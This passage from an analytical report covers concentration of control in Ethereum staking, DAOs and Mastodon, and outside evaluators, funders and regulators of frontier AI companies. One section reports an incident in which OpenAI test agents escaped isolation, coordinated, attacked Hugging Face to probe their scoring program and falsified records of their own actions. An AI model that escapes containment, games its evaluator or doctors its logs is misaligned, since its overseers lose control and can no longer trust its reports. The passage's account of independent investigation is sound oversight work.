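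Papadatos's objection is strong for slow defenders, as the earlier repair figures showed. Unlike a small clinic, Hugging Face has skilled engineers who could use GLM-5.2 in an emergency. But a ban would also take tools away from the technicians who protect clinics, who might not qualify for a frontier company's restricted model, and it would give more power to the companies that decide who qualifies.

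The danger of a new release depends on what attackers can already get. Another open model as capable as GLM-5.2 would add little danger, while the first one as capable as Mythos Preview could add a great deal. Regulators could therefore test a model against existing open models before publication, and delay it only if it would give attackers a substantial new ability. A fixed limit would stop the delay from becoming permanent, and defenders would need access to the model in the meantime.

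The greater difficulty is enforcement. Chinese companies make the leading open models, and an American rule on publication would not bind them. The US government could forbid American companies from hosting Chinese models, but criminals could still download the weights, so the ban would mainly affect law-abiding users. Moonshot's decision to leave offensive hacking skills out of Kimi 3.1, which Buterin supported, is a sign that some Chinese developers may restrain themselves. A reliable delay would need an agreement that also covered Chinese developers, because Americans can download a model the same day it is published in China.

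## Network measurements: who controls decentralised systems

Buterin wants AI programs to settle their accounts on Ethereum because it has no operator who could interfere. This reason holds only if control of Ethereum is widely spread. Researchers can partly check this because a blockchain's records are public. They have also measured how widely control is spread in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which manage shared funds and software by online vote, and in Mastodon, a social network that runs on thousands of independent servers.

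### How validators run Ethereum

Validators are accounts whose owners have locked up at least 32 ether, Ethereum's currency, as a deposit or "stake". Every 12 seconds the software picks one at random to add a block of transactions, favouring those with more stake. Other validators then vote on the block, which becomes final once validators with two-thirds of the stake approve it. Validators earn roughly 3 per cent a year on their stake and lose some of it if they cheat.

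Anyone who controls more than a third of the stake can go offline and stop new blocks from becoming final. *Geographical Centralization Resilience in Ethereum's Block-Building Paradigms* (2025) uses this threshold to calculate how many regions would have to fail at once to cause such a halt. Someone with more than half of the stake could also keep chosen transactions out of the ledger.

Few people can easily run a validator alone. *Your Loss is My Gain* (Yang, Yaish and colleagues, 2026) values the minimum deposit at over $100,000. The owner also needs a computer that stays online. Pools and cryptocurrency exchanges run validators for other people for a fee. Many pools also give depositors a token they can sell, so their money isn't tied up.

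### Three providers or 386,000 accounts

Yang and colleagues list the 50 largest staking providers in February 2026. The top six were:

| Provider | Share of staked ether | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Lido | 23.4% | 23.4% |
| Binance | 9.2% | 32.6% |
| ether.fi | 6.4% | 39.0% |
| Coinbase | 4.8% | 43.9% |
| Figment | 4.0% | 47.8% |
| Kraken | 3.8% | 51.6% |

Six providers together hold more than half, so the Nakamoto coefficient is 6. It is 3 at the one-third threshold for halting the network. *A Detailed Comparative Analysis of Blockchain Consensus Mechanisms* (2025) gives a similar estimate of 2 to 3.

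Counting accounts instead of providers makes control of staked ether look much more dispersed. About 37.1 million ether was staked, enough for some 1.16 million accounts with the minimum deposit, and it would take about 386,000 of these to pass one third of the stake. But Lido's stake alone would fill 271,000 accounts, so the number of accounts greatly overstates how many independent parties run them.

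Lido passes its deposits to outside operators. If it used 30 independent operators of equal size, each would have less than 1 per cent of the stake, and it would take eight parties to pass one third. But a DAO sets Lido's rules, and Binance holds the most voting tokens. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) says this holding is enough to guarantee the result of a vote. If Binance and Lido count as one party, they hold 32.6 per cent of the stake, just short of a third, and the coefficient falls from 3 to 2. This is a worst case, because Binance holds tokens for its customers and Lido's operators would still have to cooperate.

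*From Concept to Measurement* (2025) notes that results depend on whether researchers count machines, pools, operators or ultimate owners. *Are Crypto Ecosystems (De)centralizing?* notes that the coefficient also leaves out everyone below the threshold. It would still be 3 if the remaining 61 per cent of the stake belonged to a million households.

The HHI for Ethereum's staking providers is about 750, far below the American threshold of 1,800. *Decentralization in PoS Blockchain Consensus* (2025) finds the same pattern on other blockchains, where no HHI exceeds 500 on this scale but a small group of validators has disproportionate weight. The HHI is good at detecting a monopoly but less useful for assessing a network that three companies could halt together.

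### When validators share software

Validators with different owners can still fail together if they run the same program. Ethereum validators can choose from several independently written programs. If validators with 40 per cent of the stake ran the same one, a flaw that crashed it would stop blocks from becoming final. If they had over two-thirds of the stake, a flaw could do more damage by making an invalid block final.

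In May 2023 a surge of outdated votes overloaded two popular validator programs, and Ethereum twice stopped making blocks final, once for about 25 minutes and once for just over an hour. Validators running other software kept working, and the network recovered. The incident is good evidence that software diversity helps, but problems in two programs were enough to halt finality. Validator owners don't have to declare which program they use, so published figures for each program's share are estimates.

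### Votes in DAOs

A DAO keeps its rules and money in programs on a blockchain. Members propose changes, such as a new fee or a grant, and vote on them with tokens that anyone can usually buy. Most DAOs give each token one vote, so someone with a thousand tokens has a thousand votes.

Pahari and colleagues studied 48 active public DAOs on Ethereum, chosen for their large treasuries, using blockchain data from 1 September 2025. In 39 of them, the ten largest holders had more than half of the voting power. In the 36 that require registration, owners had registered an average of 21 per cent of the eligible tokens. Many of the rest were on exchanges or in lending programs, whose customers often cannot vote.

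Turnout is also low. *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of 342 DAOs in which participation averaged about 6.3 per cent, compared with 70 to 80 per cent in traditional corporations. If 6.3 per cent of tokens vote, someone who holds 3.2 per cent of all tokens can win alone. In the same study, voters who each had over 5 per cent of the votes on a proposal together controlled 76.2 per cent of voting power. Another study found that founders, developers and other insiders could on average decide votes alone in 7.54 per cent of 872 DAOs.

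These figures come from different samples, and turnout may be low partly because many proposals are routine. Concentration also does not always increase. *Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance* (2025) finds that the HHI of voting power in Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange, fell gradually between September 2020 and April 2022, though it remained high.

### A defence that concentrated votes

Anyone can buy voting tokens, so an attacker can buy enough to pass a proposal that empties the treasury. Ten of the 28 attacks on DAOs in an earlier study worked this way. Some DAOs therefore require voters to lock up their tokens, so that an attacker would be stuck with them as their price fell. According to Pahari and colleagues, no DAO with this rule has suffered such an attack.

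Requiring members to lock up their tokens improved defence, but control became more concentrated because many members avoid the inconvenience by using intermediaries. In Curve, another exchange, members must lock their tokens for four years to get the most votes and the largest share of profits. Many instead give them to Convex, which locks the tokens, passes on most of the profits and issues a substitute they can sell at any time. Convex gets the votes, and now controls 53 per cent of the voting power in Curve. Similar intermediaries control 57 per cent in Angle and 65 per cent in Balancer, so the Nakamoto coefficient for each of the three DAOs is 1.

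Members can also delegate their votes to someone who follows the proposals more closely, and can usually take them back. This could counteract low turnout, but most systems let each account choose only one delegate. In about a fifth of the DAOs, the ten largest delegates' share of the voting power was over 5 percentage points higher than that of the ten largest direct voters. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) attributes this partly to websites that list delegates by voting power, so newcomers see the most powerful ones first.

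### Mastodon's large servers

People have a financial reason to accumulate votes in a DAO. Mastodon is a useful comparison because nobody needs to buy influence there. Each server's administrator sets its rules, and users on different servers can follow one another through an open protocol.

*An evidence-based and critical analysis of the Fediverse decentralization promises* (Xavier, 2024) examined data from 2 August 2024 on 21,146 servers in the Fediverse, a network in which Mastodon is the most common software. Half of the active users were on 20 servers, and 80 per cent were on 189. The largest server, mastodon.social, had about 225,000 of roughly one million active users, while 82 per cent of servers had fewer than five. Even so, users were less concentrated than on social media as a whole.

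Newcomers tend to join the largest server, according to *Straddling Two Platforms* (2025). Mastodon users can move to another server later and keep their followers, but they can't take their old posts.

Servers with different administrators may rent machines from the same hosting company. *A Herd of Young Mastodonts* (2024) describes an earlier study in which failures at ten servers could have removed 60 per cent of posts. The researchers in that study suggested keeping copies of posts on other servers. Choosing those servers at random worked better than following existing connections, because the copies were more likely to end up with different hosting companies.

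Concentration gives mastodon.social less power than it would give an Ethereum provider. Mastodon.social could block other servers, but it could not rewrite their rules, however large its share of users. A user who disliked its policies could still reach much of the network from another server.

### How open protocols produce large providers

Email also runs on open protocols, and anyone can set up a server. Yet Xavier cites a study of popular internet domains between 2017 and 2021, which found that Google handled email for 28.5 per cent of them and Microsoft for 10.8 per cent.

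Nottingham's *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards* (RFC 9518) explains how this can happen. Filtering spam has made an email server much harder to run, so people delegate the job to a company with specialists. A large company can spread the cost over many customers. It can also treat a small server's messages as spam, and the server's owner can do little about it. As more people give up their own servers and move to the large company, its decisions matter more to those who still run one.

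Operators can also turn an open protocol into a closed service. XMPP, a chat standard, lets users of separate services message one another, but several of the largest services chose not to allow this. Nottingham argues that open standards may be necessary for decentralisation but cannot guarantee it. The document presents his own views, not a consensus among the engineers who write internet standards.

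Staking pools grow for similar reasons. They save people the trouble of running a computer and spread the cost of expertise across many deposits, so a few providers can become large without anyone breaking Ethereum's rules.

### Limits on large voters

Capping how many votes one member can cast would be a remedy only if a DAO could tell which accounts share an owner. Otherwise, someone with 20 per cent of the tokens could get around a 1 per cent cap by dividing them among 20 accounts. Of the 48 DAOs, 34 let people register anonymously, so they can't reliably identify shared ownership.

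Quadratic funding has the same weakness. In the earlier example, a single donor could win the $9,900 subsidy meant for 100 small donors by dividing $100 among 100 false identities, which is called a Sybil attack. One token, one vote resists this attack, because dividing tokens creates no extra votes, but it gives the rich more power. A rule that favours many small supporters works only if there is some way to verify that they are different people.

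Identity checks provide this, but they may deter people from taking part, and whoever runs them gains the power to exclude people. Goldfinch, a lending DAO, checks people's identities before they can vote, and owners have registered only 0.43 per cent of its tokens. Nexus Mutual, which offers a form of insurance, checks everyone before they can hold tokens, and 72 per cent are registered. This suggests that checking people when they join deters fewer members from voting, although it may keep others from joining.

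Letting members divide their votes among several delegates may be easier. The 0x Protocol was the only DAO in the study that allowed this, and the only one where delegation made voting power less concentrated. Pahari and colleagues suggest that exchanges could use the same method to pass votes back to their customers. One favourable case is weak evidence, and customers would still have to use the votes. Nottingham recommends making it easy to switch providers, and notes that laws can require unwilling companies to support a common standard.

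### Buterin's own assessment

On 3 March 2026 Buterin, one of Ethereum's founders, wrote that "Ethereum has been playing a very limited role in making people's lives better", according to Bankless' *Vitalik*. He proposed that Ethereum's developers see themselves as part of a wider effort to build "sanctuary technologies", free and open-source tools that help people live and work together despite outside pressure. Blockchain Commons' *sanctuary exodus* quotes his description of these technologies.

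According to Blockworks' *Thursday links*, his examples of technologies that already liberate people were Starlink, the encrypted messaging service Signal, Community Notes and open-weight AI models that people run themselves. Starlink, Signal and Community Notes each have one operator. His list suggests that a centrally run service can do more for people's freedom than a decentralised network they rarely use, at least while the service's operator behaves well.

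### Lessons for AI

In their editorial *Counterweights and Complementarities*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue that AI's need for data and computing power pushes it towards concentration. They see blockchains as a counterweight, but warn that using one does not guarantee decentralisation. The measurements support this warning. Even where anyone may take part, convenience and economies of scale can leave a few providers with most of the control. Open entry would probably do even less to spread control of frontier AI, because developing a new model costs billions of dollars, while running a validator requires a stake of 32 ether.

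Regulators could also learn from these networks what to count. If they found 50 companies selling AI services, they would need to know how many shared an underlying model, cloud provider or owner. Ethereum's thresholds would not help, because the AI market has no equivalent.

DAO turnout is weak evidence of whether citizens would take part in decisions about AI. Token holders are often investors who can sell if they dislike a decision. A patient could have much more reason to vote on the AI system her hospital uses, because she may be unable to avoid it.

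AI might also raise turnout in DAOs. Balietti and colleagues describe assistants that would watch for relevant proposals and vote according to a member's stated preferences, but warn that people could lose control of what the assistants do. If 10,000 members used assistants built on the same model, the records would show 10,000 separate voters, even though the company that trained the model could influence them all.

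## Case reports: funders, evaluators and regulators outside frontier companies

Since open entry alone would do little to spread control of frontier AI, some investors, charities and governments are trying to directly build capacity outside frontier companies. They usually announce funding or staff numbers, and much less often report results.

### A start-up programme for defence

Entrepreneurs First (EF) is an investment company that helps people find a co-founder and start a business. Its co-founder Matt Clifford announced a London programme for defensive technology in *Introducing def/acc at EF* (2024). "Def/acc" is short for defensive acceleration. Clifford had earlier advised the British government on creating its AI Safety Institute.

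Participants received living expenses for 12 weeks while they looked for partners and ideas. Entrepreneurs First could then pay $125,000 for 8 per cent of a new company, and put in another $125,000 in return for shares at a later date. The first payment values the company at:

$125,000 ÷ 0.08 ≈ $1.6 million.

Clifford's version of the idea mostly leaves out decentralisation. He wanted tools that preserve people's control over their lives, but also tools that help governments fight terrorists. He called better defensive technology "close to a free lunch" and gave missile defence as an example, overlooking the old objection that it may tempt its owner to strike first. An investor needs companies that can charge for what they make, so a programme like this is unlikely to produce an openly published vaccine recipe.

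The start-ups received credits for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft says they can train their own models there or use OpenAI's. The credits saved them money, but a company that builds its product on one supplier's cloud may find it expensive to leave.

Clifford's website confirms that the programme ran in 2024. It lists several companies that Entrepreneurs First has funded but doesn't show which, if any, came from this programme. Judging even the first link of the three-link test would require knowing which companies the participants started and what they would probably have done without the programme.

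### Buterin's own money

In 2021 Buterin gave a large amount of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu to a relief effort in India, and according to CoinGape, about $100 million of it came back to him in early 2022. He used it to set up Balvi, his fund for work on Covid-19.

Balvi gave $15 million to the University of California San Diego for a new Airborne Institute, according to the cryptocurrency site Millionminer (2023). The institute's researchers planned to study how airborne microbes form, survive and travel, and to use the results to improve indoor air. The grant created a research unit that doesn't depend on a frontier company. It would improve defence only if building owners acted on the research, and the institute's founding doesn't show that they have.

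In 2026 Buterin turned to computer security. Yellow's *Vitalik Buterin Withdraws $45M In ETH To Fund Open-Source Infrastructure Projects* reports that he set aside 16,384 ether, then worth about $45 million, to spend over several years. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI's Push on AI Safety* puts his recent funding for secure hardware and systems at about $40 million. The two figures probably cover much of the same money. If he keeps the funds in ether and its price halves, the projects will have half as much to spend.

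One named recipient is Vensa, which works on open silicon, or computer chips with published designs. A flaw hidden in a chip can defeat the security of any software that runs on it. Outsiders can look for such flaws more easily if they have the design, but somebody still has to check that the finished chip matches it. Because few factories can make advanced chips, open silicon would spread knowledge of how to produce chips much further than the ability to do so.

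Buterin's gift to the Future of Life Institute was far larger. The institute sold the donated tokens for about $500 million and later adopted a political strategy that he opposes. It had enough money to disagree with its donor, which is a good sign of independence.

### A foundation that owns part of OpenAI

The OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI, and the two have almost the same board. The foundation's resilience programme is meant to help society withstand the dangers of AI. Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* (2026) that it was finalising over $130 million in grants for biological defence, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. That is about 0.5 per cent of the $25 billion the foundation expects to spend on resilience and medical research in the coming years.

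Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs the programme, compares this work to the institutions that made electricity safe, including Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products. Underwriters Laboratories was backed in the 1890s by insurers, who lost money when faulty products started fires. The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, gains when OpenAI's business does well, so it has a weaker financial reason to fund work that might reveal problems with OpenAI's products.

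SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, received a $17.2 million grant to detect new pathogens faster. Its laboratory reads the genetic material in wastewater and nasal swabs without choosing in advance which microbes to look for, so it could detect a previously unknown engineered virus. Within a year, SecureBio wants to cut the time from collecting a sample to getting a usable result from fourteen days to three, and to take swabs in three more cities.

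If the number of infections doubled every four days, to use an invented figure, the eleven days saved would matter a great deal:

2^(11/4) ≈ 6.7.

There would be 6.7 times as many infections by the time of the slower warning as at the time of the faster one. The faster warning would help less against a disease that spreads more slowly, and it would help only if health authorities acted on it.

The grant probably changes what SecureBio does. Its laboratory could already process more than 80 samples a week but ran well below that because of the cost of supplies. The three-day system is still a target, so it is too early to say whether defence has improved.

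SecureBio also tests OpenAI's models for biological risk, which creates a conflict of interest. The grant can pay only for detection, and it places no limits on what SecureBio may publish. The staff who test the models are separate and have their own budget. In April 2026, while the grant was still pending, they published an assessment of GPT-5.5 that criticised its safeguards. On several tests, the model appeared to refuse a dangerous question and then gave closely related help.

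That is better evidence of independence than any written policy, but it is only one case. A gradual drift towards more lenient judgements would be harder to notice. SecureBio also has other donors, including Coefficient Giving, which makes it easier to refuse OpenAI's money in future. For the same reason, funders who want independent capacity could support organisations that other donors also fund.

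In September 2026, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced $1 billion for defenders in subsidised access to its cyber models, training, technical help and partnerships. The recipients may be safer, but OpenAI decides what its models will do for them and what it will charge after the subsidy ends. By comparison, OpenAI gave 14 outside policy projects $1 million in total (Chalfant, 2026, *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*), an average of about $71,000 each.

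Money from frontier companies has also produced tools that anyone testing a model can use. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helps run the company-backed AI Safety Fund, and its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports more than $5 million for 11 recipients. The Forum's *Latest from the FMF* lists SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test as a finished result. The test measures whether a model could help someone carry out dangerous work with viruses. It can reveal a danger in any company's model, including a donor's, but testing an unreleased model still requires the company's permission.

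### Six days inside OpenAI

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gave outsiders a rare chance to investigate a serious incident. OpenAI had been testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents got around their isolation and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

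Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake, so they looked for ways to trick the program that scored them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators assessed, agents also falsified small parts of the records of their own actions because they thought the scorer would check how they had reached their answers. As far as the investigators understand, OpenAI had never set up such a check.

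Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI first gave them two days in its offices and about 285 transcripts, which its staff had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a broader set of transcripts. They ended up with about 1,300, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

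The extra material substantially changed their account, so the company's first choice of data had affected what they could learn. To check the larger set, they took a random sample of 100 messages and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts had produced well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. Outsiders who can make such a check don't have to rely entirely on the company's word that it has left nothing out.

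The 1,300 transcripts were far too much for three people to read. Many ran to millions of tokens. If they averaged 2 million tokens, and a token is about three-quarters of a word, they contain almost 2 billion words. One person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 65 years to read them.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. More than a hundred of the transcripts came from agents running the same model, so OpenAI's technology was both a subject of the investigation and its main tool. The investigators found mistakes in the model's work and expect that others remain. Another developer's model, or an open-weight one on independent machines, could have provided a useful second reading.

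### What the investigators could not decide

OpenAI controlled the terms of access. The investigators agreed to answer seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked them to add. They agreed not to assess whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, whether its own investigation was sound or whether its planned fixes would be enough. They also did not examine the agents' later break-ins to OpenAI's own systems or how training had produced the behaviour. They could not test the main model involved, because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it.

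METR took no payment, but the investigators used roughly $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. It let them quote only thirty passages of the agents' original reasoning, though they could paraphrase others. In return, they could say publicly whether the removals had hidden anything important to their conclusions. They reported that nothing important was missing except where the report noted it.

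Wijk and colleagues also admit that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but an investigator with a legal right of entry would not have to worry about future invitations.

The investigation greatly improved public knowledge of the incident, but it does not show whether the defences have improved. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that stronger security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning and possibly the last one people will get.

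METR had already asked companies to log such incidents and allow independent investigation of the worst ones, according to The Decoder. It has since begun looking into incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems. This makes Anthropic the second company to allow such an investigation, though both companies could have refused.

### Evaluators with a desk and a pass

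In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly an employee's access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. An evaluator who stays for months can follow a model's development instead of reconstructing events after something has gone wrong.

Anthropic has done more to carry this out. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company equipment, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly without revealing the redacted material. Outside pressure may have influenced these rules, since Reuters had reported days earlier that both companies were seeking significant control over what reviewers published.

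OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, as Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models covertly work against their developers. The team will examine training, safety tests and internal use, and assess whether OpenAI could detect such behaviour.

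| Evaluator and company | What the evaluator can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July and August 2026 | Transcripts and messages that OpenAI supplied | A report from which OpenAI could remove any non-public information |
| METR at Anthropic | Most internal systems, but no customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture | Its findings, subject to narrow redactions it can dispute |
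| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material for a review of one part of a risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports, subject to redaction of confidential information |

Apollo's terms also bar it from publishing information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee described a problem that left no written record and OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could say that OpenAI had declined, but readers might never learn what the problem was.

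Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. OpenAI gives each evaluator the access needed for a particular assessment, which is much less than an employee has. OpenAI could reply that this is a first phase, and it will have a better answer to his criticism if later phases let evaluators choose their own questions.

Payment is a problem at Anthropic too. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, whose AI business Faculty is one of the embedded evaluators. Anthropic and Accenture already have a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess, a condition Faculty would fail. Anthropic has also discussed pilots with non-profits that would use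 their own money.

A team of six may also be too small. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell replies that large banks have teams of examiners with decades of experience, and that six people will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Bank examiners are also backed by a regulator that can order a bank to change. If METR found a serious danger just before a release, it could warn the public but not delay the release.

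### Public institutes

Government institutes can employ more people than a small non-profit and don't have to sell their services, but they too have relied on companies for access to closed models. SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute* describes 2024 agreements that let the American institute test the two companies' new models before and after release. The institute could offer advice on safety, but the agreements were voluntary and did not let it block a release.

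Britain's AISI tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and shared the results with its American counterpart. AISI has no legal power to demand access to a model, but it can test open-weight models without the developer's approval, as it did with Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

Other evaluators can also compare their findings with AISI's. Wijk and colleagues, for example, cite an AISI incident report when they note that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards. Without an outside body testing several companies' models, each company might treat such behaviour as a problem with its own set-up.

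A public institute still depends on the government that created it. President Biden set up the American institute under an executive order in 2023. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and his administration renamed the institute CAISI and changed its emphasis. A law fixing its duties and budget would protect it better, though Congress could also change that law.

### Who can make a company comply

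The European Union has the broadest powers written specifically for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and ask for access to the source code. It can require a company to reduce a serious risk and, if necessary, to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

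Under these powers, METR's staff could in principle examine a model as the Commission's experts, without the company's invitation. But the Act generally excludes research and testing on a model before it reaches the market. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran an internal model, so the Commission probably could not have inspected that test in advance. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only a few months, and the text of the Act is better evidence of its legal authority than of how it will use that authority against a powerful company.

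California's 2025 law requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report critical safety incidents to the state, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but it does not require an outside audit. Illinois has since turned to an audit law and California to a registry of auditors. An audit law makes audits compulsory instead of leaving them to the company's discretion, but if the company chooses and pays its auditor, it can favour one that is easy to satisfy. A registry could exclude auditors with conflicts of interest if the state sets strict conditions and removes those who break them, though being listed would not by itself give an auditor access to a model.

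New York City's experience with a simpler audit law is discouraging. Since 2023, the city has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to obtain a yearly audit for bias and publish a summary. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for a 2024 study and found published audits from only 18. Some of the others may not have used such tools, but outsiders cannot easily tell because the law leaves employers so much room to decide whether it applies to them. A frontier AI law would need to state clearly which companies it covers and let officials check.

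The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, has opened an inquiry into AI companies, according to Tom's Guide. The FTC can compel companies to hand over documents and can take them to court. In September 2026, leading companies signed a White House accord that provides for external auditors, but it is voluntary.

| Body | Can it demand information? | Can it stop a company? |
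|---|---|---|
| METR, Apollo and other evaluators | No, they rely on agreements | No |
| AISI | No | No |
| California, under its 2025 law | Yes, safety plans and incident reports | No, but it can seek fines |
| FTC | Yes | Only where existing law allows, often through a court |
| European Commission | Yes | Yes, for models on the EU market |

None of these bodies issued the American export order against Fable 5, the clearest recent example of a government stopping a frontier company. As that order showed, a power to stop a company can move control from the company to a single government. It spreads control only if courts, legislators or other governments can check how officials use it. European and American companies can challenge the Commission's decisions in court, so its powers meet this condition better than a sudden export order does.

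### Public computing

Outside researchers need computing power as well as permission. In a post about funding independent work, OpenAI acknowledges that research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power is often difficult for people outside the large companies. Researchers who cannot repeat a company's experiment have to accept the company's account of it.

The National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's academic research, began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024. Researchers and teachers can apply for computing time, data and AI models, and the pilot has supported hundreds of projects. It helps people who have no commercial sponsor, though it cannot compel companies to do anything. Many of these people could not have done the same work without it, so the pilot probably changed what people built.

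Some of the resource's supply came from the companies whose power it might balance. Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the 25 non-governmental founding partners, and some of them contributed credits for their own services. Researchers who use such credits to study a closed model can do so only as long as its owner allows, a limit that doesn't apply to those who run an open-weight model on a government supercomputer.

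In 2023 a government task force estimated that a full version of the resource would cost $2.6 billion over six years. By Konwinski's estimate of what a frontier model costs, that would pay for one or two at most, and the resource has to serve researchers across the whole country. Public computing on this scale could give many more people the means to check AI companies' safety claims, repair software or design better sensors, but it would not let them replace the companies' best models.
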